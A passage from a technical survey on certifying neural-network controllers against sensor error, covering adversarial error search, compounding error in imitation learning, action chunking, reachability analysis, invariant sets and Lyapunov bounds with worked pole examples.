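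The search extends paths in order of the error they require, so the first path to reach an unsafe state requires the smallest error. If the search stops before finding such a path, it still guarantees that no error smaller than the level it has reached can cause a failure from that starting state within the allowed number of steps.

Krish and colleagues tried the method on four simulated systems, using only starting states that were safe with exact readings:

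| System | Number of actions | Smallest error that led to failure, as a share of sensor range |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance between aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 0.63% |
| Flying in formation behind a lead aircraft | 16 | 7.2% |
| Cart-pole | 2 | 1.6% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 4 | 0.1% |

For the collision-avoidance system, a 0.63% error is 385 feet in distance and 2.3 degrees in each of two angles. Errors this small can bring two aircraft within 500 feet of each other. When only the direction to the other aircraft had an error, a collision required 4.96 degrees, or 1.38% of the range. Errors in all three measurements at once can therefore cause a collision at about half the size needed in the most sensitive measurement alone.

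For the cart-pole, 1.6% of each variable's range is 0.77 degrees of lean, 9 degrees per second of rotation, 0.08 units of position and 0.16 units per second of speed. The paper's table gives the angle error as 0.1338 radians, but that would be 16% of the stated range. The most vulnerable pole started 2.7 degrees from upright and failed within 15 steps, or 0.3 seconds.

None of the failures came from an error at a single step. In the two aircraft systems, most of the failing runs needed errors at more than three quarters of their steps. In the cart-pole and landing tasks, most needed them at fewer than half. This is partly because Krish and colleagues' search does not penalize a path for having more errors, so it does not favor one large error over many small ones. A single error larger than the minimum sizes the search found might still cause a failure. The result does show that errors too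 small to cause a failure in one step can cause one when they recur.

The exact minimum also provides a standard for judging attacks. On 50 cart-pole trials where the minimum was 1.6%, the learned adversary from 2021 first succeeded at 1.65% and always succeeded at 2.5%. Two other published attacks, which disturb only selected steps, first succeeded at 13.2% and 14.7%. An engineer who relied on those two would have overestimated the controller's tolerance about eightfold.

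The guarantee holds for only one starting state at a time. To compare many starting states, the researchers used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next state to try. In the collision-avoidance system, the search found a minimum of 0.65% but missed the starting state with a minimum of 0.63%, because neighbouring states had very different minimums.

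When the search runs forwards in time, the guarantee also covers only a limited number of steps, because the tree of possible paths grows with each step. The limit was 15 steps for the cart-pole and 30 for the landing task. The cart-pole has two actions, so 15 steps allow up to 32,768 paths, and a full episode of 500 steps would allow up to about 10^150. Errors too small to bring the pole down within 15 steps might still do so over a longer run. The collision-avoidance search had no fixed limit because it started from collisions and worked backwards until it reached a safe state.

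Finally, the method needs a small set of actions. The formation-flying controller originally had continuous outputs, so the researchers trained a version with 16 actions. When they fed the damaging readings to the original controller, the aircraft came close but never collided. The discretised version's minimum is therefore a poor guide to the original's tolerance.

### Compounding error in imitation learning

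A controller that imitates an expert can drift into failure even with exact sensors, because at each step its action differs slightly from the one the expert would have chosen. The same recursion applies if η stands for that difference and ρ for the Lipschitz constant of the expert's loop. A bound on sensor noise doesn't limit the difference. Research on this problem is still relevant to sensor noise because much of it concerns ρ, which is the same kind of quantity whatever the source of the error.

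Training measures the network's error only at states the expert visited. Once the network drifts away from those states, it has to act in states where nobody has checked it. A certificate that covers only logged states has the same problem.

Older theory suggested that errors accumulate mildly, growing at most polynomially with the number of steps. It relied on the probability that the copy picks exactly the expert's action. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this measure works for chess moves but not for forces or steering angles. A network can learn a continuous action to within a tiny error and still never match it exactly. Counting mismatches then gives an error rate of 100%, for the same reason that D jumps to 1 for a controller that doesn't randomise.

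Errors can provably grow exponentially even when the system settles down both on its own and under the expert's control. The proof uses two systems with two coordinates each. Part of the expert's data varies only in the second coordinate and looks the same for both systems, so it doesn't determine the network's response to the first coordinate, a. For one choice of the systems' parameters, if the network copies the response that is visible in the data, the first coordinate is multiplied at each step by 1.5 + a in one system and by −0.875 + a in the other.

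Errors fade only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1. The two systems' multipliers are always 2.375 apart, which is more than the width of that range, so no value of a makes errors fade in both. The best compromise gives each system a multiplier of size 1.1875, which enlarges an error about 5,400 times in fifty steps.

By the general theorem, for some problem in such a family, the error during a run of H steps is at least a constant times 1.05^H times the training error, up to a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. This bound applies to every learning method that uses only the expert's data and returns a smooth controller without memory, whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. If the system is unstable without control and has enough dimensions, the factor becomes 2^H and the bound applies to learning methods of any kind.

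In simulations of the stable construction, as with k = 0.1 for the pole, a better score at each step went along with a worse run. The network's error on held-out expert data fell during training, while its error when it controlled the system rose. Random actions did better than all the trained controllers because the system recovers from random actions by itself.

### What keeps the errors from growing

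Robot controllers trained by imitation now commonly use action chunking, in which the network predicts several actions from one observation and the robot carries them out before observing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback. During a chunk, the robot can't react to its drift, so a wrong reaction can't enlarge it, and the system's stability shrinks it. The chunk has to last long enough for that shrinkage to outweigh the controller's response at the next observation. If each step multiplies the drift by ρ = 0.9, a tenfold reduction takes 22 steps, and with ρ = 0.99 it takes about 230.

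Acting without reading the sensor makes errors worse on a system that isn't stable by itself. If the best controller for the leaning pole, k = 1.2, reads its sensor only at every tenth step and does nothing in between, the worst lean rises from 1.2ε to 6.2ε, because the pole keeps falling between readings. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues found chunking disastrous for a simulated two-legged runner, but helpful for a robot arm whose built-in position controller keeps it stable.

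Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, offer a different explanation. They consider physics in which a change in the state or the action changes the next state by no more than its own size, and controllers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The gap between two trajectories can still double at each step, because the physics can preserve the existing gap while the controller's response adds another of the same size. Over H steps, the error can therefore grow as 2^H. If the controller reads the state only once every k steps, its response adds at most the gap from the start of the chunk at each step. The gap then grows by a factor of at most k + 1 per chunk, which for ten steps is 11 instead of 1,024.

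The same bound holds for a controller that chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from k steps ago. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that older observations help because less error had accumulated when the robot made them. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, controllers that acted on the latest observation succeeded 69% of the time, chunked ones 89% and delayed ones 94%. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, the rates were 28%, 75% and 52%, so delay explains only part of the benefit of chunking there. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to chunked controllers learning many different delays at once, which has an averaging effect.

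In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested whether errors shrink in twelve simulated manipulation tasks by adding a small error to one action and tracking the resulting gap. When the robot replayed the expert's remaining actions without sensor feedback, the gap shrank by at least half over 24 steps in no more than 5.5% of starting states in any task. It at least doubled in 3% to 31% of starting states, depending on the task, and showed no clear change in the rest. Most of the growth came in the first few steps. Over 8 steps, the gap clearly grew in 40% to 85% of starting states.

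Giving the controller a new observation at every step rarely turned a growing gap into a shrinking one. These growth rates are averages over eight disturbed runs per state, so the worst-case ρ in the recursion must be at least as high. They weaken the explanation that chunking works because the robot's own stability shrinks errors, at least if that explanation requires a single ρ below 1 for the whole task. But each test introduced only one error, so Goyal did not measure how errors at successive steps add up.

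For systems that are unstable without feedback, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues change the training data instead. They add random noise to the expert's actions as the machine carries them out, but record the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the machine off its usual path, and the recordings show how the expert brings it back. They prove that the total squared error grows at most in proportion to the length of the run if half the training runs are noisy and half clean, the machine is stable under the expert's control, and the physics and controllers are smooth.

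The simulated runner failed catastrophically when the noisy actions were recorded as if the expert had intended them. Training only on noisy runs leaves an error that more data can't remove, because the noise shifts the machine's typical path. With the right mix of noisy and noise-free runs, one round of data collection worked about as well as methods that repeatedly ask the expert for corrections. Smoothing a controller lowers η, whereas this training affects ρ by teaching the controller to recover from a displaced state.

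## Certifying the closed loop over a fixed number of steps

Reachability analysis can prove that the machine stays safe for a fixed number of steps. For each step, it computes a set containing every state the loop could be in under any sensor errors within the noise bound, then checks that the set contains no unsafe state. Training on noisy runs can teach a controller to recover from errors, but it doesn't prove that the machine stays safe.

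### Forward reachability

Take the pole from the previous section, whose lean follows x′ = 1.2x + u, with the controller u = −0.3(x + δ) and errors of up to 0.5 degrees. Suppose it starts between −1 and 1 degree. The simplest version of the analysis repeats five operations:

1. Enlarge the set of states by the noise bound. The controller may receive any reading from −1.5 to 1.5 degrees.
2. Bound the actions for these readings. Here u lies between −0.45 and 0.45.
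3. Bound the next states. Since 1.2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2, x′ lies between −1.65 and 1.65.
4. Compare this range with the unsafe set, which here is every lean of 12 degrees or more.
5. Start again from the new range.

The method is sound because the computed range contains every possible lean, but that range is too wide. Substituting the action into the physics gives x′ = 0.9x − 0.3δ, which keeps the next lean within 1.05 degrees. The true lean never exceeds 1.5 degrees, but the computed bound grows by more than half at every step and passes 12 degrees at step 6, so the analysis would return "unknown" for a safe controller.

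The third operation causes the loss, because it combines a lean to the right with a push that the controller would apply only when the pole leans left. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, object that a controller would rarely apply both of its extreme actions at the same state. They use linear bound propagation to bound the action by linear functions of the reading, then substitute these functions into the physics before finding the largest next state. For the pole, this gives 0.9x − 0.3δ and the exact range. Li and colleagues also preserve the action's dependence on the state, by treating the controller and the physics as a single function and bounding its output.

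The same sets can also prove that a machine reaches a goal region. If the last set lies entirely inside that region, every run ends there. For both proofs, the computed sets can be larger than the exact ones, but they must contain every reachable state. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that computing the exact sets is intractable for nonlinear systems with network controllers.

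### How boxes grow when the state rotates

The shape of the sets can also cause a loss of precision. Suppose the state has two variables that oscillate, like the angle and suitably scaled velocity of a swinging pendulum. Each step rotates the state around the origin. If the possible states form a square and a step turns it by 45 degrees, the square ends up standing on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. If the analysis continues from that box, the next step widens it by another factor of √2. After 10 steps the box is 32 times too wide, although the true set has not grown.

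This is called the wrapping effect. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) gives the growth factor as |cos θ| + |sin θ| for a turn of any angle θ. Shorter steps make the problem worse. A full revolution makes the box 16 times as wide in eight steps of 45 degrees, but about 200 times as wide in 36 steps of 10 degrees.

Wrapping can make a stable loop look unstable. If each step also shrinks the state by 10%, the true set is about a third of its original width after ten steps, but the box is 11 times its original width. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) explains that the box's growth depends on the absolute values of the entries in the system's matrix, so the cancellations that keep the true set small do not limit it. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) describes the same growth between the layers of a neural network. An analysis that uses interval arithmetic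 for the controller and boxes for the states therefore loses precision both inside the controller and from step to step.

### Zonotopes and Taylor models

A zonotope avoids the loss from rotation. It consists of all the points

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₘgₘ, with every β between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and each g is an arrow called a generator. A square of side 2 has the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). To rotate the square by 45 degrees, a program rotates the generators to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the result is exact.

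Sensor error adds new generators at every step, because each error is independent of the earlier ones. With two sensor channels, 100 steps add 200 generators, and approximating the controller's ReLUs adds more. Programs limit the number by replacing some generators with a box, which brings back part of the wrapping effect.

Zonotopes also have straight edges, so they can't exactly match the curved sets that nonlinear physics produces. A rover that drives 10 metres with its heading uncertain by 30 degrees either way ends up somewhere on an arc. Any zonotope around that arc also contains points that the rover can't reach. A Taylor model describes the arc with a polynomial plus an interval that covers the remaining error. For a heading θ in radians, the polynomials 10(1 − θ²/2) and 10(θ − θ³/6) give the rover's two coordinates to within about 3 centimetres.

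A Taylor polynomial is most accurate near one point and can be very inaccurate elsewhere in a wide set. For 1/(1 + x²), the polynomial around zero is 1 − x² + x⁴ − x⁶ and so on. At x = 1.5 the function is 0.31, but the first two, three and four terms give −1.25, 3.8 and −7.6. Adding terms improves the approximation only for x between −1 and 1. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, instead use Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the function across the whole range. They changed nothing else in the calculation, so any difference in the results comes from the choice of polynomial.

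The tests of both versions used simulated oscillators whose damping depends on position, with starting sets chosen to be too wide for the Taylor version. That version's sets grew too large to use at step 17 of 100 for one oscillator and step 21 for another, so it returned "unknown". The Chebyshev version proved both oscillators safe for all 100 steps. The practical gain is smaller than this suggests. At the same polynomial degree, the Chebyshev version handled starting sets 5% to 67% wider in tests with neural controllers that use smooth units, and no wider with a ReLU controller.

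### Splitting the starting set

The approximation of the controller also gets looser as sets get wider. Suppose the controller corrects leans to the right twice as hard as leans to the left, with

u = −0.3y − 0.3·ReLU(y), where y = x + δ.

For starting leans between −1 and 1 degree, linear bounds give a lowest next lean of −1.2 degrees, while the true minimum is −1.05. Splitting the starting range into halves improves the bound to −1.125, and splitting it into quarters makes the bound exact, because the ReLU is always off in the leftmost quarter.

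Everett and colleagues compute the sets for each piece separately and take their union. They can also run simulations first, then repeatedly split the pieces whose computed sets extend furthest beyond the simulated states. With splitting, they report results five times tighter, in 1/150 of the time, than those of an earlier method that solves a more demanding optimisation problem without splitting.

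Splitting the starting range helps less when there is sensor error, because new errors enter after the split. With the original controller, u = −0.3(x + δ), a pole that starts at exactly zero can lean anywhere between −0.98 and 0.98 degrees after ten steps, so smaller pieces can't make the tenth set narrower than that. The number of pieces also grows quickly with the number of state variables, as it does when a verifier splits a controller's inputs.

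### Bounding several steps at once

Drawing a box less often can also reduce wrapping. Ten turns of 45 degrees amount to one turn of 450 degrees, which leaves a square upright, so bounding all ten steps as a single function gives the exact box. Bounding them in two blocks of five gives a box twice as wide as the true set, and bounding each step separately gives one 32 times as wide.

Analyzing all the steps together is a larger problem because the function contains one copy of the controller per step. Ten copies of the rover network have 2,560 hidden units. A common compromise is to analyze one step at a time first to get rough limits on each intermediate state, then use those limits to make the larger problem easier to solve.

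### Working backwards from failure

Forward reachability starts from the machine's current state, while backward reachability starts from the failure states and finds every earlier state from which some sequence of errors leads to failure. A machine that starts outside this set is safe for the whole horizon.

For example, under the weak pole controller from the previous section, u = −0.1(x + δ), the worst error turns a lean of size r into one of size 1.1r + 0.05. With one step left, the pole can reach the 12-degree failure limit from any lean of at least 10.86 degrees. That threshold falls to 9.83 degrees with two steps left and 4.32 degrees with ten. With 34 steps left, the backward set includes every lean, even zero.

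Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does this calculation for continuous time. It starts with a function l(x) that is positive at safe states and zero or negative at failure states, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value V(x, t) is the lowest l that the worst errors can bring about between time t and the end. If V is positive, the machine is safe from that state. A program stores V on a grid of states, sets it equal to l at the final time, and works backwards with the equation

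min{∂V/∂t + H, l − V} = 0.

The Hamiltonian H is the most negative rate of change in V that the errors can cause by moving the state. The l − V term keeps V at or below the current value of l.

The standard version of this method lets the controller choose the best action for the true state, so it assumes perfect sensing. Lin and colleagues remove this assumption in a method they call RoVer-CoRe. They keep the controller fixed and fold the sensor, estimator and controller into the physics:

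h(x, d, e) = f(x, π(q(p(x), e)), d).

Here p turns the state x into an observation, such as a picture, and q turns the observation into an estimate of the state with error e. The combined system has only two inputs, the disturbance d and the estimation error e, and the analysis assumes the worst case for both. In practice, the analysis models the estimate as x + e, with limits on e wide enough to cover every estimation error.

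To compute H, the program has to find the worst error at every grid point, which is hard when π is a large network. Lin and colleagues therefore use a verifier to bound the controller's action at each grid point over all allowed errors, then let the adversary choose any action within those bounds. This can only lower V, so the proof remains sound.

Replacing the controller with a range of actions ruined the simple forward analysis, but it does much less harm here because each grid point has its own range. The analysis therefore never pairs a state with an action meant for a distant state. For a continuous controller with one output, such as the rover's turning rate, exact bounds would lose no precision, since each action in the range results from some allowed error. With several outputs, the ranges could include combinations that no allowed error produces.

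### Taxiing and driving in the dark

In the taxiing example, a simulated aircraft moves at 5 metres per second and fails if it gets 10 metres from the runway's centreline. A network estimates its sideways position and heading from camera images, and the controller computes a turning rate from a weighted sum of the two estimates. The formula is simple enough that the worst errors always lie at the ends of their ranges, so H can be computed exactly. Computing V for a 20-second horizon took at most 2 seconds on a grid of about a million points.

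The proof held for error bounds covering up to 99.68% of the measured errors. At 99.7%, the controller failed. Lin and colleagues repeated the analysis for other pairs of weights and found some that were safe at 99.7%. In the two unsafe pairs they examined, too much weight on position made the aircraft overcorrect when the position estimate was wrong, and too much weight on heading let it drift off the runway while its estimated heading was straight.

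In the rover example, the controller is a neural network, and the error bound grows until the rover switches on its headlights. The grid has 100 points along each of three state variables and time, or 100 million points in all. Bounding the network's actions took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and computing V took 20 seconds. The backward sets were larger for the network than for the expert it imitates, partly because it imitates the expert imperfectly and partly because the action bounds are loose.

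The researchers also used the sets to decide when the rover needs its lights. They computed the longest time the rover could drive in the dark from each state and still be safe once the lights came on. The resulting rule switched the lights on slightly earlier for the network than for the expert.

A grid also adds numerical error, because the program estimates the slopes of V from neighbouring points. In the rover example, these points are about 20 centimetres apart along the longest axis. An engineer should leave a margin for this error, because even sound action bounds don't account for it.

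### Comparison with NNV 2.0

Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV 2.0, a verification tool that propagates sets. Both analysed the same rover network with one round obstacle, under the fixed error limits of half a metre and 0.1 radian mentioned earlier. NNV computed the backward set by running the physics in reverse from the obstacle, which is possible in continuous time because the controller is fixed. A smaller backward set means that the method proved more states safe:

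| Horizon | Volume of the set, RoVer-CoRe | Volume of the set, NNV 2.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores for all five horizons. RoVer-CoRe took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor, so some of the difference in speed comes from the hardware.

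The researchers attribute the growing ratio to the wrapping effect, since NNV drew a box around its set at every step. But turning the boxing off only lowered the ratio at one second from 2.38 to 2.04, so most of the gap there must have another cause, such as looser bounds on the controller or the physics. Without boxing, the number of sets grew exponentially and NNV couldn't go much beyond one second.

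The comparison also favors a grid because the rover has only three state variables. A quadrotor has twelve, so a grid with 100 points per variable would need 10^24 points. Methods that propagate sets are the realistic choice for such systems.

### FABRIC

In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) run one analysis forward from the starting states and another backward from the unsafe or goal states, until the two meet partway. If the weak pole controller starts with a lean within 1 degree and the horizon is ten steps, the forward analysis shows that the lean is at most 2.42 degrees after seven steps. Working back three steps from 12 degrees shows that the pole must lean at least 8.89 degrees at step seven to fail by step ten. The two sets don't overlap, so the pole is safe for all ten steps.

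The backward part is harder for a neural controller because a network's output doesn't determine its input. A ReLU, for example, returns 0 for every negative input. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) works around this by using forward bounds to find which states could lead to the target. Akinwande and colleagues search a large region for states that could reach the target in one step, and find the smallest and largest value of each state variable among them. These values define a box, and they repeat the search inside it, where the approximations are tighter. For a system with six state variables, their box was over 2,900 times smaller than the one from the 2022 method, which often ran out of time.

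To prove that a machine avoids a region, the backward set must include every state that might lead there, so it may be too large but not too small. To prove that a machine reaches a goal, the set may contain only states that are certain to lead there. FABRIC therefore needs two backward calculations to prove both properties, while a single forward analysis covers both. These are the times for the largest controller in each task:

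| Task | State variables | Steps | Forward analysis only | FABRIC, both properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuated cart | 4 | 20 (2 s) | 3 s | 26 s |
| Car | 4 | 50 (10 s) | 2,928 s | 793 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 10 (1 s) | 7,223 s | 14,841 s |

FABRIC was faster than the forward analysis only for the car, which has the longest horizon. But if an engineer needs to prove only that the aircraft avoids the unsafe region, FABRIC takes 4,182 seconds, which is also faster than the forward analysis. The starting sets were small; for instance, the car's initial position could vary by only 0.05 units in each direction.

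### Parallel differentiable reachability

Shen and Chou (2026) present DiffReach, a program designed for speed on larger systems, in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*. It uses Taylor models for the physics and linear bound propagation for the networks. It describes both with linear functions plus an interval, so it need not convert the states to a box before bounding the controller. Limiting the polynomials to a fixed, simple form lets a graphics processor analyse many sets at once.

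The program took 0.20 seconds to compute sets for 100 steps (2 seconds) for six simulated quadrotors coupled as if by springs, with 72 state variables in total. A single quadrotor with 12 variables took 0.14 seconds. The position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. Because simulations can miss extreme states, the true overestimate may be smaller.

A simulated arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder. With the starting set split into 512 pieces, the computed range for the arm's tip was still about 1.5 times as wide as the simulated range, though the calculation took only 0.39 seconds.

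Long horizons remain a problem. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, the computed sets had 1.9 times the volume of the simulated ones at the basic horizon. When the horizon was five times as long, the ratio rose to 18.6, excluding the 42% of trials in which the computed set became infinitely large. Splitting the ranges of the three orientation angles into eight pieces reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of trials with infinitely large sets to 24%.

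The program is also differentiable, so it can calculate how a small change to the controller's weights would change the size of the sets. Shen and Chou used this to penalise large sets during training. The resulting controllers performed nearly as well as ordinary ones and had much smaller computed sets. They also used the program to plan a real robot arm's movements about ten times per second. The guarantees for those movements apply to a learned model of the physics, so they hold for the real arm only if the model's error is also within a known bound.

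### Which proofs include sensor error

A proof about a closed loop may still assume that the controller receives the exact state. The methods above differ on this:

| Method | Sensor error in the published analysis |
|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | A new error at every step |
| Lin and colleagues | A new error at every moment, with limits that can change over time |
| Shen and Chou | Only in the starting state |
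| Akinwande and colleagues | None, though disturbances can change the next state |
| Xie and Alanwar | None |

Including the sensor error only in the starting state can greatly understate its effect. Suppose the controller u = −0.3(x + δ) starts with the pole's lean known to within 0.5 degrees. After ten steps, the lean is at most 0.17 degrees if every later reading is exact, but it can reach 1.15 degrees if every reading can be off by 0.5 degrees. A proof that leaves out later errors could therefore certify a machine as safe when ordinary sensor noise would make it fail.

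Adding the missing errors is usually straightforward in principle. The program gives the controller x + δ instead of x, with a new bounded δ for each channel at each step. This widens the sets and adds variables to the optimisation problems, so the published run times and horizons may no longer apply.

### Between the steps and after the last one

Some of these proofs cover only the instants at which the controller acts. The car in the FABRIC experiments starts at 1.5 units per second and each step lasts 0.2 seconds, so it moves about 0.3 units between checks. It has to avoid a square region 0.4 units wide, and it could cut across a corner of that square without being inside at any check. Shen and Chou's continuous-time analysis and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability also cover the time between steps.

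A finite-horizon proof covers only the steps up to its horizon. The weak controller u = −0.1(x + δ) can let an upright pole pass 12 degrees at step 34, but a proof that the lean stays below 12 degrees for 33 steps is still correct. The same 33-step bound can be proved for the controller u = −0.3(x + δ), which never lets the lean exceed 1.5 degrees.

Extending the horizon postpones the problem, but usually makes the computed sets looser and the calculation slower. The longest horizon in these examples with a neural controller is 10 seconds, while many machines run for hours. However, if the last computed set fits inside the starting set, the same proof applies again from there. Proofs based on invariant sets build on this idea.

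## Certifying the closed loop for unlimited time

In the earlier pole example, the controller is u = −0.3(x + δ), and each reading can be off by up to 0.5 degrees. The next lean is 0.9x − 0.3δ. If the pole starts between −2 and 2 degrees, the next lean is at most 1.95 degrees in either direction, which is still inside the starting range. The same calculation applies to every later step, so it proves that the lean never exceeds 2 degrees.

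### Invariant sets

The range from −2 to 2 degrees is an invariant set, because no allowed sensor error can take the pole out of it. A loop is safe for unlimited time if an invariant set contains every starting state and no unsafe state. For this controller, the range from −r to r is invariant if 0.9r + 0.15 ≤ r, so r must be at least 1.5 degrees. For the weak controller u = −0.1(x + δ), the condition is 1.1r + 0.05 ≤ r, which no positive r satisfies.

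A starting set can also be useful if the loop leaves it and comes back. The earlier loop takes p to 0.5p + 2v and v to 0.5v at each step. From starting values between −1 and 1, p can reach 2.5 after one step, but after five steps both values are between −1 and 1 again. If all the sets it passes through on the way are safe, the loop is safe forever.

When sensor noise persists, an engineer can prove at most that the pole ends up within a stated distance of upright and stays there. Nobody can prove that it settles exactly upright, because even from that position a reading error of 0.5 degrees makes the controller push the pole 0.15 degrees off. The lean settles at 1.5 degrees if the error stays constant at its limit, but keeps moving if the error keeps changing.

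The proof also assumes that the noise stays within the bound at every step for as long as the machine runs, but noise will eventually exceed a bound that covers 99% of episodes. A larger invariant set allows for some violations. Suppose the pole leans 1.5 degrees and one reading is off by 5 degrees, ten times the bound. The next lean can be 2.85 degrees, which is outside the smallest invariant set but inside the one from −3 to 3 degrees. Once the errors are back within the bound, the lean shrinks again.

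### From an action bound to an invariant set

*Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, by Wang, Weng and Daniel, combines a verifier's bound on the network with a linear model of the machine. The method looks for a limit ȳ on the readings and a limit ū on the actions that satisfy three conditions:

1. Whenever the readings are within ȳ, the network's action is within ū. A verifier proves this.
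2. As long as the states and actions stay within their limits, the model's own error stays within a limit too.
3. Noise, actions and model errors within these limits, at every step, can't push the readings beyond ȳ.

If all three hold, the readings can never leave their range. They start inside it, so the first action is within ū. That keeps the next reading inside the range, and the same argument applies at every later step.

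The third condition depends on how strongly the machine responds. If a push of one unit changes the later readings by h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, then pushes of up to ū at every step change a reading by at most (|h₁| + |h₂| + |h₃| + …)·ū. This sum is finite only if the machine recovers from a push on its own, which a balanced pole doesn't. Wang, Weng and Daniel therefore split the controller into a linear part and a remainder, and treat the linear part as part of the machine.

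The lopsided controller from the previous section, u = −0.3y − 0.3·ReLU(y), equals −0.45y − 0.15|y|. Building the linear part into the pole's equation gives x′ = 0.75x − 0.45δ + u₀, where the remainder u₀ is −0.15|y|. The effect of a one-degree push now fades over successive steps as 1, 0.75, 0.56 and so on, and these values sum to 4. Sensor noise alone can move the reading by up to 0.5 + 4 × 0.45 × 0.5 = 1.4 degrees, and the remainder can add at most four times its largest value.

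The algorithm begins by assuming that the readings stay at zero. In each round it bounds the remainder over the assumed range, calculates the range of readings that could result, and uses that as the next assumption:

| Round | Assumed limit on readings | Largest remainder | Resulting limit on readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0° | 1.40° |
| 2 | 1.40° | 0.21° | 2.24° |
| 3 | 2.24° | 0.34° | 2.74° |
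| 4 | 2.74° | 0.41° | 3.05° |
| Limit | 3.50° | 0.53° | 3.50° |

The search succeeds when the result is no larger than the assumption, which takes fewer than 30 rounds here because the algorithm widens each assumption by one part in a million. The proof then shows that the lean stays within 3 degrees, which is twice the true worst case of 1.5 degrees. If the remainder were twice as large, the ranges would keep growing until they passed the safety limit, and the algorithm would report failure, though this would not prove that the controller is unsafe.

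### The small-gain argument

An older argument from control theory uses a single number to describe the remainder, its gain γ, the largest ratio of the remainder's size to the reading's. If γ times the machine's total response is below 1, the loop's signals stay bounded. For the lopsided controller this product is 0.15 × 4 = 0.6, and the limit on the readings is 1.4/(1 − 0.6) = 3.5 degrees, the same as before.

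The two methods give different results for a controller whose response is small but abrupt. Suppose the remainder jumps to 0.1 degrees as soon as the reading passes 0.001 degrees, and never gets larger. Its gain is 100, so the product is 400 and the small-gain argument fails. A verifier bounds the remainder at 0.1 degrees, which adds only 0.4 degrees to the range of readings. Wang, Weng and Daniel prove that their conditions can be met whenever the small-gain conditions hold.

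### The cart-pole test

The test used a network with 16 units per hidden layer, trained to balance the cart-pole in OpenAI Gym by applying a continuous force. Many such networks earn a perfect score in training but become unstable in longer simulations. The researchers therefore changed the reward to penalise squared deviations of the state and the force.

Noise affected only the angle reading, and the property to be certified was a limit on the pole's true angle. The paper measures both in units of 0.014 degrees, the most noise that the small-gain argument could certify. With the angle limited to 50 units (0.7 degrees), the new method certified noise of 5.3 units (0.074 degrees). The comparison favours the small-gain argument, because its gain was estimated by sampling and may be too low for a valid proof. Still, 0.074 degrees is less than the quantisation error of many angle sensors, including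 the invented sensor described earlier.

Wang, Weng and Daniel also designed a damaging noise sequence. For each past step, the linear model gives the direction in which an error at that step would move the pole now. The attack makes every error as large as allowed and chooses its sign so that all the errors push the pole the same way. Because the loop tends to oscillate at its natural frequency, the errors switch sign in time with the oscillation and excite a resonance, as well-timed pushes do on a playground swing.

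With noise of 5 units, the designed sequence moved the pole by 31.4 units within 2,500 steps (50 seconds). Random noise of the same size moved it by no more than 5.2 units in a million steps. The standard deviation under random noise was 1.1 units, so an engineer who fitted a bell curve to the simulation would have considered a deviation of 31.4 units impossible. For noise below one unit, the attack reached the certified bound, so the bound was exact there. Above one unit, the attack fell short of the bound.

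These results are for a model linearised around the upright position, and the researchers set its error to zero. In a second experiment, they fitted a linear model to data from the nonlinear simulator and estimated its error by refitting it to 100 synthetic versions of the data. With 100 episodes of 30 steps, they could certify nearly as much noise as with the true linearised model. But the spread among the refitted models mainly measures the effect of limited data. It may not account for the nonlinearity that any linear model leaves out, so the proof applies to the real cart-pole only if a separate bound covers that nonlinearity.

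The method also worked for a version of the network that rounds its force to a few fixed levels. Such a controller may have no resting state even with exact sensors. The theorem shows that the loop stays bounded but does not show that it settles. The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters under persistent noise.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number, like an energy, that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. With exact sensors, the proof has to show that V falls by at least a fraction κ at every step:

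V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(state).

V then shrinks towards zero and the machine approaches its target. The plain distance from the target often fails this test. In the loop with p and v, a velocity of 1 turns into a position of 2 after one step, so the distance grows. But V = |p| + 8|v| falls by at least a quarter at every step. From p = 0 and v = 1, it goes from 8 to 6 to 4.

Sensor noise adds a term b, the most that an allowed error can raise V in one step:

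V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(state) + b.

After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value plus b/κ. This is the error recursion with V in place of the gap between two runs. For the pole with u = −0.3(x + δ), V can be the size of the lean, with κ = 0.1 and b = 0.15. The final distance b/κ is then 1.5 degrees, and a pole that starts at 10 degrees is within 1.55 degrees of upright after 50 steps. The set of states with V ≤ c is invariant for any c that is at least b/κ.

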